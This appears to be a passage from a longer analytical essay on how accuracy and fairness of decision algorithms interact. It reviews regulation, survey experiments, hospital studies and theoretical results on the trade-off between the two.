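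States are moving in the other direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). HUD similarly argues that its own regulations for recipients of federal funds lead organizations to consider race to avoid liability.

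This is an objection to counting unintended gaps at all, no matter how accurate the alternative is. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination gives an unintended gap no weight of its own at any level of accuracy, so a sum of accuracy and fairness terms can represent that law.

### Separate duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act deals with bias and accuracy in separate articles. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit or select job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. The duty to look for bias does not depend on how accurate the system is, and providers do not have to compare their systems with less discriminatory alternatives.

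However, having separate duties of fairness and accuracy does not always mean that their effects simply add up. As with applicants' claims to equal and accurate treatment, it depends on how the two are combined. If a regulator admits only systems that meet both duties, the two interact, because fairness affects the decision only when a system is accurate enough. If the regulator instead imposes a fixed fine for each breach, they do not interact, because the fine for unfairness is the same however accurate the system is.

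These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also broadens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may help providers measure gaps between groups, since they cannot calculate a group's error rate without knowing or estimating who belongs to it.

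## Do people's judgements show this interaction?

In principle, someone's ratings of the lender's four models are enough to reveal an interaction. If the person adds up accuracy and fairness, the smaller gap raises the rating by the same amount at high and low accuracy, so if its effect differs between the two, there is an interaction. Researchers have asked thousands of people to weigh accuracy against fairness, but some of their experiments don't allow this comparison, and the published analyses of the others mostly omit it.

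### A fairer algorithm or a more accurate one?

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of the options to estimate the effect of each. The participants, 1,975 US adults, chose algorithms for lending, insurance and healthcare, making 12 choices each (23,700 in total). An "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as gender but misclassified one group more often. An "equal impact" algorithm removed that disparity but was less accurate.

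| Feature | Levels | Share choosing the fairer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by choosing the fairer algorithm | 5, 10, 20 points | 65%, 56%, 39% |
| Extra misclassification of one group by the other algorithm | 5%, 10%, 20% | 47%, 53%, 61% |
| Accuracy of the other algorithm | 70%, 80%, 90% | 52%, 55%, 54% |

People chose the fairer algorithm about three percentage points more often when the other algorithm's accuracy was 80% or 90% than when it was 70%. This could be a mild form of the lender's view, with fairness counting for more at high accuracy. But diminishing returns to accuracy would produce the same pattern, even if people just add a utility for accuracy to a separate utility for fairness. Suppose someone values a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at 12 units, a rise from 80% to 90% at 8, and removing the disparity at 10, whatever the accuracy. This person will reject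 the fairer algorithm if it lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, but accept it if it lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%.

A better test is whether the size of the disparity matters more at one baseline accuracy than at another. Raising the disparity from 5% to 20% makes the equal treatment algorithm worse without changing the fairer one, so the resulting shift toward the fairer algorithm reflects how bad people think the extra disparity is at that baseline accuracy. The shift averages 14 points, but the article does not report it separately for baselines of 70% and 90%.

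The experiment is large enough for this test. Three baselines and three disparities make nine combinations, with about 2,600 choices each. If we treat the choices as independent, the difference between the shift at 70% and the shift at 90% has a standard error of about two points. If people ignored the disparity at 70% accuracy and cared about it at 90%, the difference would be much larger. Mourali and colleagues have made their data available, so the test does not require a new survey. They also asked people to rate each algorithm's acceptability on a five-point scale. The ratings of the equal treatment algorithm at different accuracies and disparities are close to the four ratings described above.

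The wording would complicate the result. Participants read, for example, that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". If they took this as a ratio, the gap in percentage points would depend on accuracy. With equally large groups and 90% accuracy, the error rates would be about 9.1% for men and 10.9% for women, a gap of 1.8 points. With 70% accuracy, they would be about 27.3% and 32.7%, a gap of 5.5 points. Someone who adds a utility for accuracy to a utility for the gap in points would therefore react more strongly to the stated 20% at low accuracy, and would look like the regulator. Mourali and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract description may have made the real-world difference hard to appreciate.

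Averages can also hide interactions. If half the participants shared the lender's view and half the regulator's, the two patterns could cancel out in the average. The participants did differ in other ways. After adjusting for the features of each choice, the estimated probability of choosing the fairer algorithm was 66% for Democrats and 33% for Republicans. Twelve choices across three settings are too few to work out how each person combines accuracy and fairness.

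The survey question also rules out the lender's main reason for ignoring a disparity, which is that nobody will use the model. Participants had to say which of the two algorithms the company "should use going forward" and could not reject both, even if the one they chose was only 50% accurate. A lender taking the survey might therefore care about the disparity at every level of accuracy.

### A follow-up that cannot detect an interaction

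Mourali and colleagues ran a second experiment with 594 people, which covered only loan decisions and presented errors as counts out of 100 applicants. The equal treatment algorithm was right about 90 applicants in 100 in every condition, and the gap between men and women in wrongful refusals was 4, 10 or 20 points. The equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15% of qualified applicants of each sex and was 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points less accurate overall than the equal treatment algorithm. Mourali and colleagues left the 20-point loss out of the main analysis because some participants saw a refusal rate of 917% instead of 17%, due to a typing error.

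The estimated probability of choosing the fairer algorithm fell from 83% at a 2-point loss to 68%, 38% and 15% at losses of 5, 10 and 15 points, and it rose from 29% to 50% and 73% as the gap grew. Mourali and colleagues then compared a statistical model in which the two effects were independent with one that let the effect of the loss depend on the gap. The model with interactions fitted better (chi-squared 21.99 with 6 degrees of freedom, p = .001), but five of its six interaction terms were not significant. The simpler model had a lower, and therefore better, BIC (2,578.1 against 2,602.7), a measure that penalizes extra terms heavily, and the researchers kept that model.

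Neither model can show whether people's values are separable. The fairer algorithm never has a gap, and the other is always 90% accurate. If v is the value someone assigns to a combination of accuracy and gap, then

advantage of the fairer algorithm = v(90 − loss, 0) − v(90, gap)

The first term depends only on the loss and the second only on the gap, whatever function v is. So even someone whose values contain a strong interaction will show no interaction between loss and gap. One example is someone who multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap, both written as fractions.

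| | Gap of 4 points | Gap of 20 points | Effect of the larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 points | 0.880 − 0.864 = 0.016 | 0.880 − 0.720 = 0.160 | 0.144 |
| Loss of 10 points | 0.800 − 0.864 = −0.064 | 0.800 − 0.720 = 0.080 | 0.144 |

The larger gap adds 0.144 to the fairer algorithm's advantage at both losses, because the algorithm with the gap is always 90% accurate. To detect this person's interaction, the researchers would have to vary that algorithm's accuracy, as they did in the first experiment.

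If the better fit of the model with interactions is not just chance, it must therefore have another explanation. The statistical model allowed people to differ in how strongly they favoured the fairer algorithm overall, but assumed that everyone reacted equally strongly to a given loss. If people differ in this too, their choices could show an interaction even if no one's values include it. People might also judge an algorithm partly by comparing it with the one next to it.

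"Accuracy" also had an unusual meaning in these examples. With a 20-point gap, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refuses 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women. If there are as many qualified men as women, that is 15% overall, the same as under the fairer algorithm. The fairer algorithm therefore moves wrongful refusals from women to men without adding any, so all the lost accuracy must come from approving people who will not repay. If half the applicants are qualified, a 15-point loss of accuracy means that wrongful approvals rise from 5% to 35% of unqualified applicants. Participants were weighing equality among qualified applicants against the bank's losses, and they might have answered differently if lower accuracy had meant more wrongful refusals.

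### Error rates that vary independently

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used a design that could detect an interaction. They asked 9,030 US adults to compare human or algorithmic decision-makers who either released or detained defendants before trial or granted or refused loans. Each person evaluated ten pairs. Every decision-maker had a crime or loan default rate and two rates of wrongful detention or refusal, one for white people and one for minorities. The researchers drew all three rates independently, from 10% to 50% in the crime version and from 0% to 10% in the loan version. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two rates of wrongful decisions.

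The table shows how much a one-point increase in each number lowered the probability that people chose a decision-maker, in percentage points.

| | Crime version | Loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Wrongful decisions, minorities | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Wrongful decisions, white people | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The gap had the smallest effect in both versions. In the crime version, eliminating a gap of 20 points had about the same effect as lowering both rates of wrongful detention by three points each, since 20 × 0.2 = 4 and 3 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 4.2.

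These estimates also imply that people would, on average, reject levelling down. Suppose the minority rate is higher and a judge detains more innocuous white defendants to match it. Each extra point on the white rate subtracts 0.6 for the additional wrongful detentions and adds 0.2 for the narrower gap, a net loss of 0.4.

Participants saw the two rates but not the difference between them, so some may have ignored the gap because they did not calculate it. Bansak and Paulson found that people who took longer over the survey, or who had a college degree, did not give the gap more weight, but nobody knows how participants would have responded if the table had displayed it.

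The main analysis is a linear regression with one term for each row of the table and no term that lets the effect of the gap depend on the crime or default rate. Bansak and Paulson checked the response to each number and found that it was roughly a straight line. This does not rule out an interaction, because each line averages over all values of the other numbers. Suppose people multiply an accuracy utility by a fairness utility, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Raising fairness by 0.1 then adds nothing at the lowest accuracy and 0.1 at the highest. On average it adds 0.05 wherever fairness starts, so the plot of average value against fairness is a straight line.

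The supplement to the article contains plots better suited to finding an interaction. They show isocurves, lines that join combinations people like equally well, from models that allow curved responses and interactions. If responses to each number are linear and add up, the isocurves for two numbers should be straight and parallel. Bent or fanned-out isocurves would point to an interaction, at least in the probability of being chosen. The article uses the curves to study how people trade one measure for another, and reports no test of whether the gap matters more at some crime or default rates. The data are public, so other researchers could run that test.

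The regression contains an interaction between the two groups' error rates, as does any formula with a term for the gap between them. On these estimates, lowering the minority rate by one point is worth 1.0 when the minority rate is above the white rate, but only 0.6 when it is below. So people's choices depend on how the two rates compare, but we can't tell from this whether that comparison matters more when decisions are accurate.

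### Trading one for the other

Experiments often show that people will give up some fairness for a benefit, or some benefit for more fairness. *Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation* reports two conjoint experiments with 973 Black Americans, about pretrial detention and traffic cameras. The researchers randomly varied the disparity between groups and the net effect on harmful outcomes. Participants would tolerate some disparity in exchange for certain net improvements for their community.

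That finding is compatible with people simply adding separate values for benefits and fairness. Anyone who gives positive weight to both will accept a larger disparity if the benefit is large enough. Only an interaction would make the acceptable exchange depend on the starting point in a way that no sum of separate utilities for the two measures could reproduce. Because the researchers varied disparity and net effect separately, they could test for this by checking whether the same increase in disparity mattered less when the policy greatly reduced detentions.

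*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Those who compared fairness with accuracy chose among four options. In the hiring version, the system could favor brunettes strongly and otherwise be correct, favor them moderately and be slightly incorrect, favor them slightly and be moderately incorrect, or not favor them and be highly incorrect. The share who chose one of the two more accurate options ranged from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison sentences.

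Bias and accuracy fall together across these options. No two options have the same accuracy, so we can't tell from people's choices how much they value a reduction in bias at one level of accuracy, let alone whether they value it differently at another. Someone who chooses the most accurate option might care little about bias, care a lot about accuracy, or think that fairness is worthless in a system that is usually wrong.

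### Ratings of fairness instead of overall value

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the four-ratings test, reported in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They described a cancer prediction system to 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning, and asked them to rate the fairness of different models from 1 to 7. In some questions a model was 95% accurate for one racial group and 85% for the other, and in others it was 75% and 65% accurate. The ratings were much the same for both 10-point gaps.

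This is weak evidence against the idea that accuracy affects how fair people think a given gap is, because Tong and colleagues compared average ratings side by side in a small sample and then pooled the two levels. The ratings also concern only fairness, while the lender's view is about overall value. To test for the lender's interaction, the researchers would have to ask participants which model the hospital should use, or how good each model is overall.

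The ratings depended more on what participants thought caused the gap. When models trained separately for each group also differed by 10 points in accuracy, the model that kept this difference got the highest average fairness rating. It was rated higher even than a model that gave both groups the higher accuracy. Participants seem to have used the separate models as a baseline, which neither the accuracy score nor the gap captures. An analyst who did not know the baseline could mistake its effect for an interaction between accuracy and the gap.

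People may also include accuracy in what they mean by "fair". In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people to judge models for granting bail. Of these participants, 39% rated at least one model as no more than somewhat biased but also no more than somewhat fair. One called a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants, but added that 35% "still seems like a high error rate". In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, some participants made the opposite connection and described unfair results as inaccurate.

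Such answers make fairness ratings depend on accuracy, but fairness and accuracy need not interact in overall value, because an evaluator can count the complaint about errors as part of the accuracy utility. Harrison and colleagues did not vary overall error independently of the gap, so their results do not show whether people cared less about equal treatment when errors were common.

### How reviewers combine several scores

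Clearer evidence of an interaction comes from academic peer review, although the scores there do not measure fairness. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analyzed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. Kitch and Shah fitted formulas ranging from a plain weighted sum to one that assumed only that a higher score never lowers the rating. The weighted sum was the worst at predicting ratings it had not been fitted to.

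That result alone could mean that the reviewers' single-measure utilities are curved, which is compatible with adding them. But the value of an improvement also depended on the other scores. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. For example, reviewers give less credit for clear writing when the rest of the paper is poor. This resembles the lender's view, except that the credit shrinks gradually and never reaches zero.

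There are two reasons for caution. First, a change of scale might remove the interaction. If the increase of 0.4 takes a weak paper from 2 to 2.4 and the increase of 1.2 takes a strong one from 6 to 7.2, both ratings rise by 20%, so their logarithms rise by the same amount. Second, nobody assigned the scores at random. A reviewer who is enthusiastic about a paper may raise every score along with the overall rating, so the pattern may partly reflect how reviewers fill in forms.

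Kitch and Shah also prove that fitting a weighted sum to people's judgements can misrepresent what they care about when accuracy and fairness interact. Suppose an evaluator assigns 1 to algorithms that are both accurate and fair and 0 to all others, so the two measures matter equally. A data set contains 10 algorithms that are both accurate and fair, 30 that are only accurate and 10 that are only fair. The best-fitting weighted sum without a constant gives accuracy a weight of 1/7 and fairness a weight of 3/7. Fairness appears three times as important as accuracy only because the data set has more algorithms that are only accurate than algorithms that are only fair. Bansak and Paulson's survey avoids this imbalance by using independent random numbers.

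Thresholds may be common in moral judgments too. Kitch and Shah cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules to decide who should have priority for a donated kidney. A person can apply a threshold to one measure and still judge the whole by adding up each measure's separate contribution. There is an interaction only if passing the threshold on one measure changes how much another counts, as with the lender's accuracy floor.

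### From what people prefer to what should count

Kinney hopes to collect data on human judgments to test the weighted sum, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. None of the experiments described here tests condition D directly, because they involve algorithms with known scores and D concerns lotteries. A direct test would offer people the earlier choice between Together and Apart, with accuracies on both sides of most people's thresholds. Researchers would have to tell them whether anyone will use a model that turns out to be inaccurate. They would also need to ask each person enough questions to analyze that person's answers separately, as in metric elicitation.

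If most people preferred one of the lotteries, they would be violating D, but that would not prove D wrong, since people also make mistakes about probability that no one would build into a theory of rational choice. Their reasons would matter more than their number. Someone who prefers the good scores together because an inaccurate model will never be deployed has given a reason that others can assess, unlike someone who misread a percentage.

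Indifference would not show that Kinney is right either. Participants may be indifferent because they have not noticed which scores occur together, just as some of Bansak and Paulson's participants may not have noticed the gap. People's stated priorities can also differ from their choices. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly for the most important goal in pretrial release, 26% named equal rates of wrongful detention and 20% named low rates, but the same group gave low rates much more weight in their choices. We cannot tell from the survey whether the stated priorities or the choices better reflect what participants would endorse on reflection.

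An average also doesn't show who would be harmed. In the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, the estimated probability of choosing the fairer algorithm was 62% for women and 49% for men, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for white participants. If applicants have a claim to equal treatment, a majority that cares less about it cannot remove that claim by voting. Survey evidence bears more directly on the questions Kinney leaves to moral and political deliberation, such as how much weight to give each measure.

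## How does the interaction change which algorithm is judged best?

Suppose an evaluator must choose among three new algorithms, P, Q and R. P is the most accurate, R is the fairest, and Q does fairly well on both measures. The table gives their accuracy utilities (a), fairness utilities (f) and overall values under three formulas. The first formula adds the two utilities with equal weights. As accuracy rises, fairness matters more in the second formula, as for a milder version of the lender, and less in the third, as for a milder version of the regulator.

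| | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy utility | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Fairness utility | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| 0.5a + 0.5f | 0.725 | 0.800 | 0.775 | Q, R, P |
| 0.5a + 0.5af | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.585 | Q, P, R |
| a + 0.5f(1 − a) | 0.963 | 0.880 | 0.790 | P, Q, R |

The rankings differ because one more unit of fairness is worth different amounts at different levels of accuracy.

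| Value of one unit of fairness | At P's accuracy | At Q's accuracy | At R's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5f | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5a + 0.5af | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| a + 0.5f(1 − a) | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

R has 0.45 more fairness than P and 0.35 less accuracy. In the sum, the extra fairness adds 0.225 to R's score and the lower accuracy subtracts 0.175, so R ranks above P. In the second formula, the extra fairness adds only 0.135 at R's accuracy, which is too little to make up for the lower accuracy, and R drops to last place.

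Q ranks above P under the second formula but below P under the third. At P's level of fairness, accuracy is worth 0.75 per unit in both formulas, so P's lead of 0.15 in accuracy is worth 0.1125. Q's lead of 0.30 in fairness is worth 0.12 in the second formula, slightly more than P's accuracy lead, but only 0.03 in the third.

These rankings alone do not prove that an evaluator's values contain an interaction, because a sum with other weights can also produce them. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, a sum ranks the algorithms Q, P, R, and with 70% it ranks them P, Q, R. The difference between a sum and an interaction appears when accuracy changes, for example when P and Q both lose 0.60 of their accuracy utility and keep their fairness.

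| Formula | Better at the original accuracies | Better after both lose 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 60% on accuracy | Q | Q |
| 0.5a + 0.5af | Q | P |
| Sum, 70% on accuracy | P | P |
| a + 0.5f(1 − a) | P | Q |

Both formulas with an interaction reverse which algorithm is judged best, but a weighted sum cannot do this, whatever its weights. An evaluator could reproduce the reversals by transforming the utilities, as with the logarithm in the auditor example, but that would change which risks the evaluator takes.

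If fairness counts only at or above a minimum level of accuracy, the algorithm judged best can depend on where that floor is set. Suppose fairness and accuracy have equal weight. With the floor at an accuracy utility of 0.7, R gets no credit for fairness, and Q scores highest with 0.80. With the floor at 0.9, Q gets no credit for fairness either, and P scores highest with 0.725.

### One algorithm at several hospitals

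An algorithm used at several places has a separate measure vector at each. Suppose algorithms X and Y could both run at the same two hospitals, which have the same number of patients.

| | Hospital 1 (accuracy, fairness) | Hospital 2 (accuracy, fairness) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Y | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.75, 0.75) |

The hospitals have the same structure as the lotteries Together and Apart, except that both outcomes happen, but to different patients. The next table compares the average of the two hospitals' overall values with the value the formula gives for the average scores.

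| Formula | X | Y | From the average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5f | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.5a + 0.5af | 0.668 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| a + 0.5f(1 − a) | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.844 |
| Floor at 0.7, equal weights | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.750 |

Averaging accuracy across the two hospitals hides a difference that matters to any evaluator who values fairness more at some levels of accuracy than at others. The error from using averages is largest when the evaluator gives no credit for fairness below a minimum accuracy. The average accuracy of 0.75 is above that minimum, so the evaluator would give credit for fairness at both hospitals, although neither algorithm is accurate enough at hospital 2.

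For the two formulas with a product, evaluators need only the averages and the covariance of accuracy and fairness across hospitals. The covariance is 0.0225 for X, which tends to score high on both at the same hospitals, and −0.0225 for Y. With an accuracy floor, evaluators need to know how fair the algorithm is at the hospitals where it is accurate enough. Reports should therefore list both accuracy and fairness for each hospital.

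Such a list is useful even to someone who adds the scores. Using X at hospital 1 and Y at hospital 2, where each is better, gives an average sum of 0.825, compared with 0.750 for using either algorithm at both hospitals.

### How accuracy and fairness vary across hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at each of ten US hospitals and tested them at the others. The middle half of the AUCs lay between 0.778 and 0.832, and the middle half of the gaps in false negative rates between minority patients and others lay between 4.6 and 16.8 percentage points. The gaps did not vary in step with AUC or calibration, so Singh and colleagues recommend auditing fairness separately. An evaluator who cares about fairness only at some levels of accuracy also has to match the fairness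 and accuracy results hospital by hospital.

The gaps sometimes disadvantaged the minority group and sometimes the majority, so they could partly cancel in an average. Pooling the hospitals into four regions made the AUCs more similar, with the middle half between 0.795 and 0.813, but the middle half of the gaps still ranged from 1.8 to 7.4 points. Some of the variation may be noise. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, of whom three to seven would have died at death rates typical of these data. With five deaths, failing to predict one more would raise the false negative rate by 20 points.

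Accuracy and fairness can improve together. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) used 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida to test models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They tested one of these, a US government model, both with its published coefficients and after retraining it on local data.

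| | Maryland, published | Maryland, retrained | Florida, published | Florida, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Racial gap in false negatives | 10 points | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| Racial gap in false positives | 11 points | 4 points | 13 points | 8 points |

An evaluator who values both measures would choose the retrained model in each state, with or without an interaction. The racial gaps also tended to be smaller in hospitals where a larger share of patients were Black. Wang and colleagues warn that smaller gaps do not necessarily mean better care, because both Black and white patients had unusually high readmission rates in the Maryland hospitals with the largest shares of Black patients.

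In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. For one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. An evaluator must then weigh the overall gain against the loss for one group, and the choice can depend on the interaction between accuracy and fairness.

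An algorithm that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models that performed well on data from the source they were trained on also tended to perform well on data from elsewhere, but that fairness did not carry over as consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient attribute, the models that were fairer on data from the original source tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere. A hospital that adopts an outside algorithm may therefore be able to predict whether it will meet a minimum level of accuracy, but not how fair it will be if it does.

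### When a measurement falls close to the floor

Suppose a lender measures a model's accuracy at 81%, with a standard error of 2 points, and counts fairness only if the true accuracy is at least 80%. That 80% floor is half a standard error below the measurement. If the measurement errors are normally distributed and the lender has no other information about the model, there is about a 69% chance that the true accuracy is above the floor.

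Uncertainty about whether a model meets the accuracy floor can change which of two models is judged better. Suppose the first model's small gap is worth a fairness credit of 0.40 if the model meets the floor and nothing otherwise. The second model's larger gap is worth 0.32 on the same condition, but its measured accuracy of 83% gives it a 93% chance of meeting the floor. If the lender takes the measured accuracies at face value, the first model gets more credit. If the lender instead weights the credit by each model's chance of meeting the floor, the expected credit is 0.28 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, before counting the second model's higher accuracy.

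Uncertainty about a model's true accuracy also smooths out the jump at the floor. With a standard error of 2 points, the chance of meeting the 80% floor is 16% for a model measured at 78%, 50% for one at 80% and 84% for one at 82%. A lender who has a sharp floor and takes expected values therefore treats measured accuracy much as someone with the S-shaped multiplier treats true accuracy.

A standard error of 2 points corresponds to about 385 test cases. To be 95% sure that a model measured at 81% meets the floor, the lender would need about 4,200. Also, if a lender tests ten models that are all 78% accurate, and their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will measure 80% or more. The lender can guard against this by testing the chosen model again on new cases. If overall value is instead a sum that is linear in accuracy, these problems are less serious, because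 a small error in measured accuracy causes only a small error in overall value.

### Does higher accuracy bring more fairness?

What engineers can build determines how often evaluators face a choice like the one among P, Q and R. If the most accurate algorithm is also the fairest, it gets the highest score under every formula that increases with both accuracy and fairness.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that accuracy and one kind of total unfairness are tied together when the outcome has only two values, such as repayment and default. The result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. The total combines two kinds of unfairness:

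- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score.
- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.

Each difference has a weight that is larger when it concerns more people and when both groups are well represented among them. The identity is then

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

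The last term is one group's share of the people who repay minus its share of the people who default. It depends on the applicants, not the algorithm.

In the lender's table of 200 applicants from the beginning, for example, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group A makes up 50 of the 82 applicants who repay (61.0%) and 50 of the 118 who default (42.4%), a difference of 0.186. The total must therefore be 0.16 × 0.186, or about 0.030.

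We can check this by adding up the parts. The scores are calibrated in each group, so miscalibration is zero.

| | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| Defaults | 0.32 | 0.235 | 0.085 | 0.144 | 0.012 |

Those who repay make up 41% of all applicants, and 61% of them are in group A and 39% in group B, so their weight is 0.41 × 0.61 × 0.39. The two contributions add up to 0.030, as the identity requires.

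With the same applicants, halving the squared error would halve the total. If an evaluator measures fairness by this total, a more accurate algorithm is always fairer, and an interaction cannot change which algorithm is judged best. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as competing goals. The identity also implies the earlier impossibility result, because the total is zero only if the algorithm is perfect or the base rates are equal.

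But few evaluators would measure fairness by this total alone. Unfairness toward one group can cancel unfairness toward the other, so the total can be near zero even when the gaps are large. An evaluator may also care about one part of the total more than the rest. Suppose the lender wants creditworthy applicants in both groups to have the same average score, without changing the accuracy or calibration in each group. The difference among defaulters would then have to grow from 0.085 to 0.207. Particular fairness measures can therefore get worse while the total stays the same or falls.

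Elzayn and Goldin tested this on four data sets, including COMPAS. They gave four kinds of model more and more information about each person and recalibrated the scores. As the squared error fell, total unfairness fell too, close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, the result mainly shows that estimates from ordinary samples are accurate enough for the identity to be used in practice. The division between miscalibration and imbalance shifted as the models improved, and some components changed sign.

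They also tested standard methods for making algorithms fairer. Reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew when the methods reduced accuracy. In the COMPAS data, reducing the imbalance among people who reoffended increased the imbalance among those who did not and reversed its direction. In some other data sets, both imbalances shrank.

Accuracy and fairness are less closely related when the outcome can take many values, such as income. Total unfairness then depends on whether the prediction errors are concentrated where one group is concentrated, and a more accurate algorithm can have more total unfairness. For approve-or-refuse decisions, the identity still holds if accuracy is measured as the squared error after replacing each decision with the repayment rate among the people who received it. Two algorithms with the same percentage of correct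 decisions can differ on this measure, so requiring at least 80% correct decisions does not by itself limit total unfairness to a particular level.

### A causal argument for a trade-off

Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they define fairness in causal terms. They consider a prediction fair only if it blocks some or all of the routes that link a protected attribute, such as gender, to the prediction. For example, the direct route leads from gender to salary, and an indirect route might run through education or type of work. A third, which they call spurious, comes from background factors such as age that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

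In a simple version of their example, half the employees are men, and salary is

salary = α × (1 for men, 0 for women) + γ × job level + chance

The best prediction uses both gender and job level, and its only error is chance. To remove the direct effect of gender, Plecko and Bareinboim predict γ × job level, which raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Adding α/2 to every prediction halves this increase to α²/4 and still treats men and women with the same job level alike. The remaining increase is unavoidable if the prediction must keep the coefficient γ on job level, so accuracy and fairness still conflict whenever gender has a direct effect.

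The most accurate prediction uses all the information available, so a rule against using some of it cannot improve on that prediction. In the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect of race, through criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, lowered AUC by around 12% and the disparity in predictions by 5%. Removing the spurious effect, through gender and age, lowered AUC by 6% and the disparity by 3%. Removing the direct effect lowered AUC very little. These estimates depend on the assumed causal diagram, which leaves out hidden common causes.

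This result is consistent with the accounting identity because the two use different standards of fairness. A perfect predictor has no miscalibration or imbalance, so improving accuracy moves an algorithm toward fairness by that standard. But if gender affects salaries, a perfect predictor of salaries reproduces that effect and is unfair by the causal standard. Plecko and Bareinboim make the same point about studies that find little or no trade-off, since these studies often measure fairness by equalized odds.

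An evaluator's choice of fairness measure therefore affects how often the interaction matters. With error-based measures, better data or training may improve both accuracy and fairness, and the evaluator can often choose an algorithm without deciding how fairness should depend on accuracy. With causal measures, the best available algorithms are more likely to resemble P, Q and R, where the more accurate algorithms are less fair. Even then, an algorithm already in use may be much worse than the best available, so it may be possible to improve both its accuracy and its fairness.

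### Testing for an improvement on both measures

An evaluator can look for such an improvement before choosing a formula. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical test of whether another algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups and have a smaller gap between them. The test is meant for disparate-impact disputes over less discriminatory alternatives. Because accuracy has to rise for both groups, levelling down does not count as an improvement.

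The analyst first splits the data at random into two parts and uses one to find a promising alternative, by any reasonable method. The analyst then uses the other part to test separately whether the alternative is more accurate for the first group, whether it is more accurate for the second, and whether its gap is smaller. The alternative passes only if all three differences are statistically significant.

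A single split may give a lucky result, and an analyst who wants to find an improvement could keep splitting until one appears. With twenty independent tries, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over several splits and use the median p-value, which must be below 0.025 for a test at the 5% level. They prove that, with enough splits, this procedure is harder to manipulate than a single split, as long as repeating the single-split test takes so little effort that an analyst would be tempted to do it.

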